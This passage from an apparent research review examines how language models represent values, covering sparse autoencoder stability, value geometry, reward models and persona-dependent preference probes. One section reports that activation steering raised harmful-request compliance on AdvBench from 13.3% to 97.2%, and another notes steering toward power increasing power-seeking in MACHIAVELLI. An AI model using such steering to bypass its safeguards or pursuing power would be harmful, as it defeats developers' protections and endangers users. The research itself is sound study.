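Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each entry in one autoencoder to an entry in the other, and counted the two as shared if their directions and their readouts each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of entries were shared between autoencoders with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between those with 32,000 entries trained on Pythia-160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

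Many of the unshared entries had clear meanings, so a sensible label doesn't indicate that an entry would be learned again. Larger dictionaries and more active entries reduced agreement, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with the original penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the entries are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

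Later studies found that agreement was higher in some settings and depended strongly on k. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of entries were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and almost none with k = 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted which entries would be stable, with a score of 0.869 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A researcher who has one autoencoder with an entry called "fairness" can therefore estimate, without training a second autoencoder, whether the entry would reappear in it.

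Comparing runs also helps to identify failures that can't be seen from labels alone. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The share of stable entries collapsed, but automatic tests of interpretability could still give the entries high scores. However, an entry that recurs in every run need not have the meaning that its label suggests, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

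### Tests with known features

Researchers can test whether an autoencoder recovers the true features by building the activations themselves from known features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. To imitate the long tail of rare concepts in real text, they gave the most common features about a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in an activation and the rarest about a 1 in 300,000 chance. The autoencoders had the right number of entries and the right sparsity.

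All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but the other three still found almost none.

The test is harsher than reality in one respect, because each activation packs 20 features into 100 numbers, whereas the same researchers' autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B used 80 to 320 entries for 2,304 numbers. But TopK handled this crowding when the frequencies were equal, so its failures in the realistic version are mostly due to the rarity of some features. On real activations, autoencoders whose directions could not move far from random starting points did nearly as well as normal ones on the usual measures, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. High scores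 on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested autoencoders on features that come in nested pairs, where one appears only if the other does. None of the 200 autoencoders recovered all 256 features, and the best setting matched an average of 3.6% of them, despite nearly perfect reconstruction. However, the codes were hardly sparse, using at least 75 entries on average to describe 64 numbers when about 8 or fewer would have been enough. The result shows that training can settle on a dense solution even with a sparsity penalty, but it provides little evidence about what a sparse solution would have contained.

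### Solving for each code separately

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) proposed removing the encoder. Its method, ConSDL, finds the code for each activation by solving an optimisation problem with the current dictionary, then uses these codes to improve the dictionary. To keep this process stable, ConSDL chooses the active entries and then recalculates their strengths without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise make them too small, and it penalises entries that are active together and point in similar directions.

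ConSDL recovered the true features and their strengths almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including ones with 12,288 features and very unequal frequencies. On activations from two language models and two vision models, the average similarity between dictionaries from different runs was 0.84, and the average correlation between codes was 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six older designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best older design on each measure. ConSDL therefore mainly improves how the method decides which dictionary entries a text activates, and it needs more computation than the older designs. Choi and colleagues tested only small models.

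Across the artificial settings, agreement between runs correlated closely with recovery of the true features (0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes), which supports using agreement as a stand-in when the true features are unknown. However, the artificial features occurred independently, and values do not. A stronger solver could also go wrong on less tidy data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used correlated and hierarchical artificial features, and found that one design with a more expressive encoder improved its reconstruction by using interference between features, without learning the true ones.

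Consistency doesn't determine how finely to divide a concept either. On Pythia-160M, a ConSDL entry for plants in a small dictionary corresponded to several entries in a larger one, for species, cultivation and flowers. Similarly, "fairness" could be one entry in a small dictionary and split into equality and proportionality in a large one, even if both dictionaries were reproducible.

### Rare, overlapping and graded values

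The theorems and tests concern features in general, so applying them to values is an inference. The simplest problem is rarity, since much text has nothing to do with loyalty or proportional fairness, and autoencoders tend to miss features that seldom occur. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable entries mostly respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones more often respond to phrases and broader meanings. Autoencoders might therefore find a common value fairly reliably.

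Co-occurrence is a greater difficulty. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions. Honesty and politeness sometimes occur apart, which is enough to meet the variety condition, but these cases may provide very little evidence for separating them.

Suppose that 98 of 100 texts express both honesty and politeness, one expresses only honesty, and one expresses only politeness. A dictionary with an entry for each value needs 98·2 + 1 + 1 = 198 active entries across the 100 texts. A second dictionary has one entry for the sum of the two directions and one for honesty, and its entries can be subtracted as well as added. It needs two active entries for the text that is only polite, so its total is 199. The first dictionary, which is the correct one, is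 sparser by only half a percent, a difference that imperfect training could easily miss. If the two values also have equal strengths whenever they occur together, the second dictionary needs only one active entry for each of the 98 texts. Its total falls to 101, so the correct dictionary is no longer the sparsest.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) found that an autoencoder whose dictionary has too few entries also merges correlated features, because rebuilding several features badly can reduce the error more than rebuilding one well. When two features tend to exclude each other, the entry for one includes a negative amount of the other. An entry for security might therefore include a negative amount of stimulation, much like the contrast pairs for security discussed earlier.

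Values also form hierarchies. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proved that an optimal dictionary never contains an entry that is active only when another is. For example, it cannot have separate entries for "dog" and "labrador". It has to replace "dog" with something like "dogs other than labradors", or split it into breeds. If every honest act in the texts also counts as good, an optimal dictionary could not have separate entries for honesty and for goodness in general.

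In the earlier example, honesty and politeness share a component g of general goodness. A text that expresses both values can be described with two entries, one for each overlapping value, or with three entries for three orthogonal concepts. A sparse autoencoder would learn the two-entry description, even if later layers responded to g on its own. The absence of a "goodness" entry would therefore result from the method's objective and would not be evidence about the network.

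Graded families also violate the condition on angles. In a perfect circle of 20 values, a text that expresses both neighbours of a value equally produces the same activation as a text that expresses only the middle value, nearly twice as strongly. The sparsest code uses only the middle value for both texts. Bhalla and colleagues found a related problem with real graded concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, such as years and colours. The autoencoders split each concept into stretches represented by different entries, and needed far more entries than the concept has dimensions. A graded concept can be divided into stretches in many equally good ways, which would explain why different runs produce different entries.

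### A subspace for a family of values

Gerasimov and colleagues found that entries can be unstable even though the space they span is stable. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, with 16,384 entries each. About 52% of the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much text only lowered the unstable share to about 8%. But the main directions spanned by the unstable entries in one run also accounted well for the unstable entries in the others.

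An artificial example suggests how this can happen. It had 80 features in general positions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. An entry for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, because each run divided the plane differently, although these entries spanned a similar space each time.

Twenty values in a plane would resemble those 20 features, so the finding that these values occupy this plane could be reproducible even though identifying a particular entry as the one for tradition is not. The claim about the plane would also be easier to defend, because the plane's dimension doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, and replacing a whole block of related concepts has a definite meaning even if the axes inside it are unknown.

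The evidence from GPT-2 doesn't yet support such a claim about values. The unstable entries had little to do with values, and their subspace was large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the activation's. A subspace of that size captures about 60% of the squared length of a random vector, so runs would agree somewhat by chance. A five-dimensional subspace of a 768-number activation would capture less than 1%. Finding the same five dimensions in every run would be strong evidence that they belong together, particularly if equally large groups of unrelated entries agreed less.

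Someone also has to decide which entries belong to the family. Bhalla and colleagues grouped entries by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. This recovered known families, including one for political bias, and worked better than grouping entries by the angles between them. But it could also group values that merely occur together in the texts, even if the network represents them separately.

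A family subspace does not show which direction inside it is honesty and which is politeness, and it could not support a claim that the model represents the two separately. But it would let researchers study that question with far fewer rated texts, because a linear probe for honesty has to learn 768 weights from the full activation and only five inside a five-dimensional subspace.

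## What experiments find when they look for several values at once

Most researchers who study several values in one network choose the values first, collect texts for each, and compare the resulting directions. The easiest test uses kinds of value that people rarely confuse, such as the goodness of a deed and the correctness of a sentence.

### Good deeds and good grammar

Cho and colleagues wrote 17 sentences about actions that range from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd. They made four versions of each, with anywhere from zero to four or more grammatical errors, so that morality and grammar varied independently across the 68 sentences. People rated the morality and grammar of each sentence from −10 to 10, with about 41 raters per sentence on each scale. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.05.

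For Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.46. The model gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar, while people had rated it 8.22. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water, which contains an error and which people had rated 4.95. The correlation also appeared in larger models, at 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B.

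Some models did distinguish grammar from morality. The table shows how five models' grammar ratings correlated with people's ratings of grammar and of morality. The last two columns come from a second task, in which the models rated prices.

| Model | Grammar ratings with human grammar | Grammar ratings with human morality | Price ratings with retail price | Price ratings with human morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
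| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The last three models in the table separated morality from grammar about as well as people did. Gemma 3 27B mixed morality with grammar but hardly with price, while GPT-5.4 nano did the opposite. A single general sense of goodness affecting every judgement would not explain this difference.

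The mixing mostly ran one way. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's and barely changed when sentences contained grammatical errors. Cho and colleagues do not know why, but one possible cause is that morality varies more than grammar in the test sentences. Suppose the directions for morality and grammar are 60 degrees apart and morality varies three times as much. If the network reads each value along its own direction, the grammar reading will correlate at 0.83 with morality, while the morality reading will correlate at only 0.16 with grammar.

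The researchers also measured the models' activations. They computed a moral direction as the difference between the mean activations for 48 virtuous and 48 harmful actions, and a grammar direction in the same way from correct and incorrect sentences. They then took the dot product of each of the 68 sentences' activations with both directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two sets of dot products correlated at up to 0.75. They were also correlated in Qwen3 32B, although its ratings kept the two values apart. This is possible if its later layers read grammar with something closer to a dual readout, which ignores the overlap between the directions. Correlated dot products are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot tell two values apart.

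The grammar experiment's main weakness is its small size. The 68 sentences describe only 17 actions, so a peculiarity of one action affects four sentences, and a test that treats all 68 as independent overstates the precision. But awkward wording alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the correlation in people was near zero on the same sentences.

### What the price task asks

For the second task, Cho and colleagues put an object at one of four price levels in the background of each action. In the kidney sentence, for example, the narrator notices the nurse's watch, which ranges from a cheap Casio to a Patek Philippe. The models had to rate the sentence by the value of the "purchasable good involved in the scenario", from −10 for nearly $0 to 10 for $1,000,000 or more.

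The researchers didn't give people the task they gave the models. They scored the models against retail prices. For this set, they report a correlation of 0.05 between those prices and people's moral ratings, which confirms that the design was balanced but doesn't show that people would have ignored morality when rating the goods.

People might well have been unsure what to rate. One sentence describes selling counterfeit cancer medication next to a clock, and both the medication and the clock have a price. Another describes crashing into an ex-partner's parked car. The model is also told to rate the sentence, so if it cannot determine which object to rate, it might instead rate how good the whole scene seems. That would produce a correlation with morality even if the model represented price and morality separately.

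Gemma 3 27B's accuracy of 0.81 shows that a model can do the task as intended. Across the 12 models in the paper's main table, those that followed retail prices more closely were less influenced by morality, with a correlation of about −0.7 between the two measures. This could be because models that misunderstand the task rely on morality instead, or because interference from morality makes models inaccurate. Ratings from people who saw the same prompt would help to distinguish the two explanations.

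### Flipping the moral direction

Cho and colleagues tested for interference by changing the activations. Ordinary ablation of the moral direction did not work reliably, so they subtracted twice the component along it:

h' = h − 2(h·v)v.

A sentence with a moral component of 3 therefore ends up with −3. In Qwen2.5 7B, flipping the component raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and retail prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. It also made the grammar ratings more accurate but did not change ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals.

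The model evidently had more information about prices than its original ratings showed. But completely reversing the moral signal should not have improved the price ratings. Suppose a rating equals the price reading plus k times morality. A complete reversal would change the plus to a minus. Because price and morality are unrelated in these sentences, the rating would correlate equally well with price either way. The flip probably reversed only part of the signal, and this part then cancelled some of the rest. The model's moral ratings support this explanation. Their correlation with human norms fell from 0.92 to 0.68, whereas a complete reversal would have made it negative.

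So the experiment is good evidence that moral information disturbs the price ratings, but it doesn't establish that v carries all of that information. It also doesn't settle whether the disturbance arises because the model's representations of price and morality overlap or because the question can be read in two ways. Weakening morality would help in either case.

### Twenty values and a theoretical circle

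Schwartz's values allow a different kind of test because his theory predicts how much they should overlap. *Steering Geometry*, from September 2026, used a collection of 26,428 examples for 20 values. Each example has a question, an answer that expresses the value and an answer meant to be neutral. Nearly all the examples come from a set of 9,324 arguments that people had labelled with values, and a language model wrote the neutral answers. The researchers sampled 200 examples per value, extracted 20 vectors with each of seven steering methods, and subtracted the average vector. They then compared the 190 pairwise cosines with those the values would have if they lay exactly on Schwartz's circle, which would confine all 20 directions to a plane.

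The table shows the rank correlation between the two sets of cosines for Qwen3.5-9B. The last column shows how much more often the base model chose the answer that expressed the target value.

| Method | Match, base model | Match, instruction-tuned model | Steering gain, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 points |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 points |
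| Vector optimised for the right answer | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 points |
| Vector optimised for preferences | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 points |
| No steering, raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | none |

Vectors that steer about equally well can have very different geometry. A difference in means reflects where the texts lie in activation space, whereas an optimised vector only has to change the model's answer. If each optimised vector contains a large arbitrary part, the cosines between them will be mostly noise. Failing to find a circle among these vectors is therefore weak evidence against a circle in the network.

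The steering gains varied more between methods in Llama-3.1-8B, where difference in means gained 17.6 points, the sparse autoencoder method gained 19.9, and the three methods that optimise outputs gained between 6.0 and 7.5. The evidence that the match falls after instruction tuning comes from one model, Qwen3.5-9B, so the fall may not occur in other models.

A more serious problem is that the circle may come from the arguments rather than the network. People often gave one argument several labels, so the collection has nearly three examples for every original argument. If arguments for tradition also tend to appeal to conformity, the two vectors will be similar even if the network's directions for the two values are unrelated.

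To check whether multiple labels explained the match, the researchers used a sample that favored arguments with a single label. In Qwen3.5-9B, the match fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for the sparse autoencoder method and from 0.46 to 0.32 for difference in means. The match for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change in the sample may explain some of the decline. Only about half of the arguments in this sample had a single label, and even those may express values that nobody marked. Multiple labels could explain a good part of the match, but they do not seem to explain all of it.

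### How surprising a match of 0.51 is

*Steering Geometry* reports a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for the match of 0.51. The test treats the 190 cosines as independent observations, but they all come from 20 vectors. Each vector is used in 19 of the cosines, so one badly extracted vector affects 19 observations.

A fairer test would shuffle the names of the values many times and count how often a random order matches the circle at least as well as the real one. The standard test would be roughly right if the cosines between the vectors had no pattern. In an unfavourable case, the 20 vectors would lie on a perfect circle of their own, with the values in random order. A rough calculation for this case, which treats the chance overlap between the two circles as Gaussian, gives a match of 0.51 or better about once in 3,000 shuffles and 0.33 or better about once in 200.

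The main result would therefore probably still be significant under a proper test, but the published p-value is too low. Weaker matches are more doubtful. Falcon-7B's match of 0.20, for example, has a reported p-value of 0.007, which would rise to about 0.03 in the unfavourable case.

The researchers also drew a fresh sample with none of the original examples. The match hardly changed for difference in means (0.44) and fell moderately for the sparse autoencoder method (0.45). This is stronger evidence of a stable pattern than the p-values are, although the fresh examples come from the same sources and have the same overlapping labels.

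The paper argues that the geometry matters because vectors that match the circle better also affect other values more nearly as the theory predicts, strengthening neighbours and weakening opposites. Across seven methods and two models, the match with the circle had a rank correlation of 0.84 with this kind of transfer. But the steering gain on the target value had a correlation of 0.78 with it, and 14 cases are far too few to conclude that the match predicts transfer better.

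### Six moral foundations with a common component

Moral foundations should overlap simply because they are all moral. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, from August 2026, trained a separate linear probe for each of six foundations in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with similar length, structure and topic. All 15 cosines between the probes' weight vectors were positive and averaged 0.26 in a middle layer.

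The choice of neutral texts could create such a common component by itself. Suppose that the texts for two concepts have average activations m₁ and m₂, and that a researcher subtracts the same neutral average n from both. Let the three averages have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. The dot product of the two resulting directions is then

(m₁ − n)·(m₂ − n) = n·n = 1.

Each direction has a squared length of 2, so their cosine is 0.5, although the two concepts have nothing in common.

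The paper demonstrated this effect with six non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. When all six probes shared one pool of 40 neutral statements, their average cosine was 0.53, about twice the 0.26 for the moral probes. When each concept had its own matched counterparts, the average was 0.013. A shared neutral baseline can therefore produce a common component, but it does not explain the moral probes' 0.26, because those probes also used matched counterparts.

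The control is less informative about what the moral foundations share. Tense and formality have no obvious connection, so there is little reason to expect their directions to overlap. Six related concepts outside morality, such as six sports or six illnesses, might well have a positive average cosine even with matched neutral twins. The moral sentences may also be more emotional than their twins, and the paper acknowledges that it had no control for emotional charge. The comparison shows that the foundations have more in common than six unrelated concepts do, but what they share could just as easily be emotion as morality.

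The size of the common component also depends on the method. In the first layer, differences in means had an average cosine of 0.41 for the same foundations, compared with 0.22 for the probe weights. Some difference is expected because probe weights are readouts rather than directions. For the 60-degree pair, the directions have a cosine of 0.5, but their dual readouts have a cosine of −0.5. The effect should be milder here because training a probe on one foundation doesn't require it to ignore the others completely.

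The paper also used 300 short moral dilemmas that each set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. If the network simply added up the values in a text, the direction for each kind of dilemma should lie largely in the plane of its two foundations. At the best layer, an average of only 12% of the direction's squared length lay in that plane, compared with 4% for planes of two unrelated foundations. Part of the remaining 88% may reflect style, since the dilemmas are stories and the original sentences are plain statements. With 16 training pairs per kind of dilemma, part of it is probably noise.

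### Whether fairness belongs with care

The six probes did not cluster into the two groups that Moral Foundations Theory proposes, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. In the middle layer, the average cosine similarity was 0.27 for probes in the same group and 0.26 for probes in different groups. A significance test could not have given a p-value below 0.10, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways.

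*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examined seven base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. The researchers wrote or adapted about 200 scenarios for each of five moral foundations and for ordinary social norms, and computed difference-in-means vectors from them. They tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled with a single foundation. To see how far apart two groups of posts lay along a vector, they measured the average distance, in standard deviations, that one group's scores would have to move to match the other's.

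Fairness posts were closer to authority posts than to care posts in 12 of the 14 models, all except the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in every model. Sanctity was clearly separate from the rest in 12. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the distance was 0.07 between loyalty and authority and 0.82 between sanctity and authority.

Tuned models share most of their training with their base versions, so the results from the 14 models are not independent. The vectors also transferred rather weakly to Reddit. In a typical base model, a randomly chosen loyalty post scored higher on the loyalty vector than a post about social norms in 56% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. For authority, the easiest foundation, the figure was 61%. Both figures come from the foundation's best layer among those where its vector pointed the right way. In the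 base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers on average. Loyalty and authority may therefore look alike partly because the loyalty vector detects loyalty poorly.

The probes in OLMo-2 1B nevertheless somewhat support the same pattern. Their highest cosine was between loyalty and authority (0.33), and fairness was closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26). This agreement is more persuasive than the count of 12 out of 14 because it comes from a different family of models, different texts and a different measure. The 0.03 gap for fairness is tiny, though, so the loyalty–authority result is firmer.

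*Steering Geometry* seems to contradict this, because it found that vectors from the same group of foundations had cosines about 0.1 higher than vectors from different groups. But it used the revised theory, which splits fairness into equality, grouped with care, and proportionality, grouped with authority. If the fairness scenarios in the 14-model study dealt mainly with cheating or undeserved rewards, its fairness vector would mostly represent proportionality, and its position near authority would be what the revised theory predicts. Whether fairness lies closer to care or to authority therefore depends on how fairness is defined.

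### Helpfulness and harmlessness in reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's replies, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on people's preferences for helpfulness, for harmlessness or for both. In each model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant texts. The helpfulness and harmlessness models shared about 50% of these neurons, compared with 30% for random selections spread over the layers in the same way.

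In the models trained on both objectives, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on tests of harmlessness and by 4.4 on tests of helpfulness. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The researchers also copied the shared neurons' activations from the helpful and the harmless models into the models trained on both. On tests of harmlessness, the two sets of activations tended to push accuracy in opposite directions, with an average agreement of −0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1. They hardly conflicted on tests of helpfulness, where the average agreement was −0.04.

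Some neurons are probably very active on almost any text, and these would appear in both selections without representing either value. The same neurons can also represent two values along perpendicular directions, so the shared neurons do not show that the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness overlap.

It is also doubtful that these models learned two values. On one test, the harmless models preferred the right reply in 99% of cases that called for a refusal but in only 6% of cases that called for an answer. For the helpful models, the figures were 12% and 91%. Tanwar and Atanasova may have trained one set of models to prefer refusals and the other to prefer compliance. If so, the conflict in the shared neurons would reflect a single choice between refusing and answering rather than two separately represented values.

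### How far the results depend on the method

The studies all find partial separation, but this is weak agreement, since any result between complete overlap and complete independence would count as partial. Even within the same model, how much separation they find often depends on a choice the researchers made.

| Measurement | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Match with Schwartz's circle, Qwen3.5-9B base | 0.46 (difference in means) | 0.11 (optimised for the right answer) |
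| Average cosine of six moral foundations, OLMo-2 1B, first layer | 0.41 (difference in means) | 0.22 (probe weights) |
| Average cosine of six non-moral concepts, OLMo-2 1B | 0.53 (shared neutral texts) | 0.013 (matched neutral texts) |
| Correlation of moral and price readings, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 (layer 9) | −0.80 (layer 17) |

In the last row, sentences about good deeds score higher along the price direction in the earlier layer and lower in the later one. Cho and colleagues found the same reversal in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B. Any claim that morality and price are entangled in one of these models therefore has to include the layer, because the relation can be positive in one layer and negative in another.

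Better texts can remove some of this dependence. Cleaner pairs changed the results of both ConVA and VIAS a great deal, and the matched neutral twins did the same for the non-moral concepts. Even if researchers agreed on the texts and the method, a cosine would still depend on the coordinates in which they measured it. Behavioural tests avoid that problem but raise others, as the price task shows.

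*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* tested how much the texts matter by recomputing the six foundation directions in OLMo-2 7B from scenarios that other researchers had written and validated. The cosine between each foundation's original and recomputed directions ranged from 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty). Directions for different foundations from the same set of texts were much more alike, with an average cosine of 0.41 for the original sentences and 0.62 for the scenarios. Averaging only five scenarios per foundation adds noise, which lowers the cosines between the two sets. The test also used a shared neutral baseline, which raises the cosines within each set. Even allowing for both effects, a direction called "authority" in this model depended heavily on who had written the examples.

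## From representing a value to holding it

Suppose that a direction for honesty has passed every test, and that its readout ignores politeness, fairness and all other values. The model then has a separate concept of honesty. To conclude that honesty is also one of the model's values, we would need three more claims:

1. The concept affects what the model writes.
2. When the model chooses between actions of its own, it uses the concept to compare them and favours the honest one.
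3. It does this regularly, across different tasks, prompts and roles.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Ablating the concept of cruelty in a model that writes crime novels would change the novels, even if the model didn't favour cruelty in its own choices. A model that refuses to help torturers also needs the concept, because it has to recognise cruelty to avoid it. A cruel model and a kind one could therefore have the same direction for cruelty, and steering along it could change the behaviour of both.

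### Pushing a concept into a decision

*BACH-V* trained probes for ten values, including equality, curiosity and rest, on texts that discuss each value in the abstract. In all six models tested, the probes also responded to the matching value in stories that never named it and in written reasoning about decisions.

The researchers then steered the model along the probes' directions in three tasks: judging whether an abstract text was relevant to a value, judging whether a concrete event was, and choosing between two actions, such as searching for hidden treasure or going home safely. Steering towards a value made the model more likely to call an event relevant to it and to choose the action that expressed it, but did not change its judgements of abstract texts. The researchers suggest that abstract values may act as "stable anchors" in the network.

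They also mention a simpler explanation, which seems more likely to me: the model was already nearly certain about the abstract texts. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds of an answer, a probability of 50% rises to 88%, but a probability of 99.9% rises only to 99.99%. The researchers had removed such one-sided cases from the events and decisions but not from the abstract texts. A fair comparison would need abstract texts that the model was equally unsure about.

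The decision task shows that amplifying a value concept can influence a choice, but not how much the concept influences choices without amplification. Before steering, the model was on average about evenly split on the remaining cases, so those cases reveal little about which values it favours.

### Values expressed with and without an instruction

A chatbot that praises tradition after being told to prioritise it may only be following instructions. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han and colleagues compared the directions for values expressed with and without such an instruction. They had models answer 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, both without a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) and with one that told them to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the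 value. For each value, they used a difference in means to compute an "intrinsic" vector from the answers given without a system prompt and a "prompted" vector from those given with one.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two vectors for each value pointed in partly similar directions. To separate their effects, the researchers removed from each vector the part that lay along the other and steered with the rest. The table shows how much steering raised the model's scores for the target value, averaged over ten values and five languages. The questionnaire asks how similar the model is to a described person.

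| Steering vector | Questionnaire (1 to 6) | Free answers (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the prompted part | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the intrinsic part | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect and the intrinsic vector kept 27%. In free answers, both kept about half, so the prompted vector's advantage depends on the test, perhaps because a model can score well on a questionnaire by following an instruction literally.

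Further evidence links the prompted vectors to obedience. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each of ten values and found that the differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along the average difference while a system prompt urged it to comply with harmful requests. The attack success rate on the AdvBench requests rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. A prompted vector for security thus seems to contain a general tendency to follow the prompt, unrelated to security.

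The intrinsic vectors do not necessarily represent held values, because answers that expressed a value and answers that did not were often replies to different messages. Someone who asks about wedding customs will probably get an answer that mentions tradition, whatever the model favours. The vector for tradition may therefore partly represent the subject of the conversation. Neurons specific to the intrinsic vector for achievement, for example, responded to mentions of personal projects and setbacks.

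Steering still affected more than vocabulary. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. As in *BACH-V*, these results show how the concepts can affect behaviour when someone amplifies them.

The component shared by the intrinsic and prompted vectors also reproduced much of Schwartz's circle. Two dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared directions. Knowing how people's values relate to one another would produce the same pattern, so this result does not establish that the model has a human-like system of values.

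*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this second explanation. The researchers gave six language models, including GPT-4, a 57-item value questionnaire 300 times for each kind of prompt. With basic instructions, the correlations between values did not resemble those in people. When each prompt told the model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as someone who obeys all rules and laws, the correlations came close to the human ones. The basic instructions were at a disadvantage, because repeated answers to one prompt vary much less than answers from different people. But the human pattern appeared when the models answered as many different people, so it is better evidence of how the models represent people's values than of which values they hold themselves.

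### A direction for overall preference

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, started from choices instead of value words. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B many pairs of tasks and recorded which task each model chose. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers that task to others. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations.

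On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The probe also tracked changes in preference. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt made a model choose tasks about cheese more often and raised the probe's scores for those tasks. Across many such prompts, changes in choices correlated with changes in scores at about 0.95.

The researchers steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. As they varied the strength from negative to positive, the probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering did not work this way in Qwen, so the evidence that the direction controls choices comes from one model.

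This is closer to evidence of a held value than the ability to detect honesty in a story is, because the direction both predicts and changes what Gemma chooses. But what the direction represents depends on the role the model is playing. The researchers wrote an answer to each task into the model's side of the conversation, then compared harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics. Under Gemma's default persona, a helpful assistant, the harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower on average. When a prompt told Gemma to be a man who enjoys cruelty, they scored 1.15 higher. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, which mostly captures what a text is about, still scored them lower. In Qwen, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

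Similarly, Gemma's probe gave true statements higher scores than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations, although nobody had trained it to recognise truth. When the prompt described a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to −1.84. The probe's direction apparently represents whatever suits the current persona, so any claim that Gemma holds honesty as a value has to specify the persona.

The personas seem to share part of this representation. The probe trained on the default assistant predicted the cruel persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, even though the two personas' utilities had a correlation of −0.15. That is better than assuming the cruel persona has the assistant's preferences, but it explains only about 6% of the variance. Steering with the same direction changed the choices of all six prompted personas. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic instead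 of prompting it, the probes hardly transferred, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05 for the two directions of transfer.

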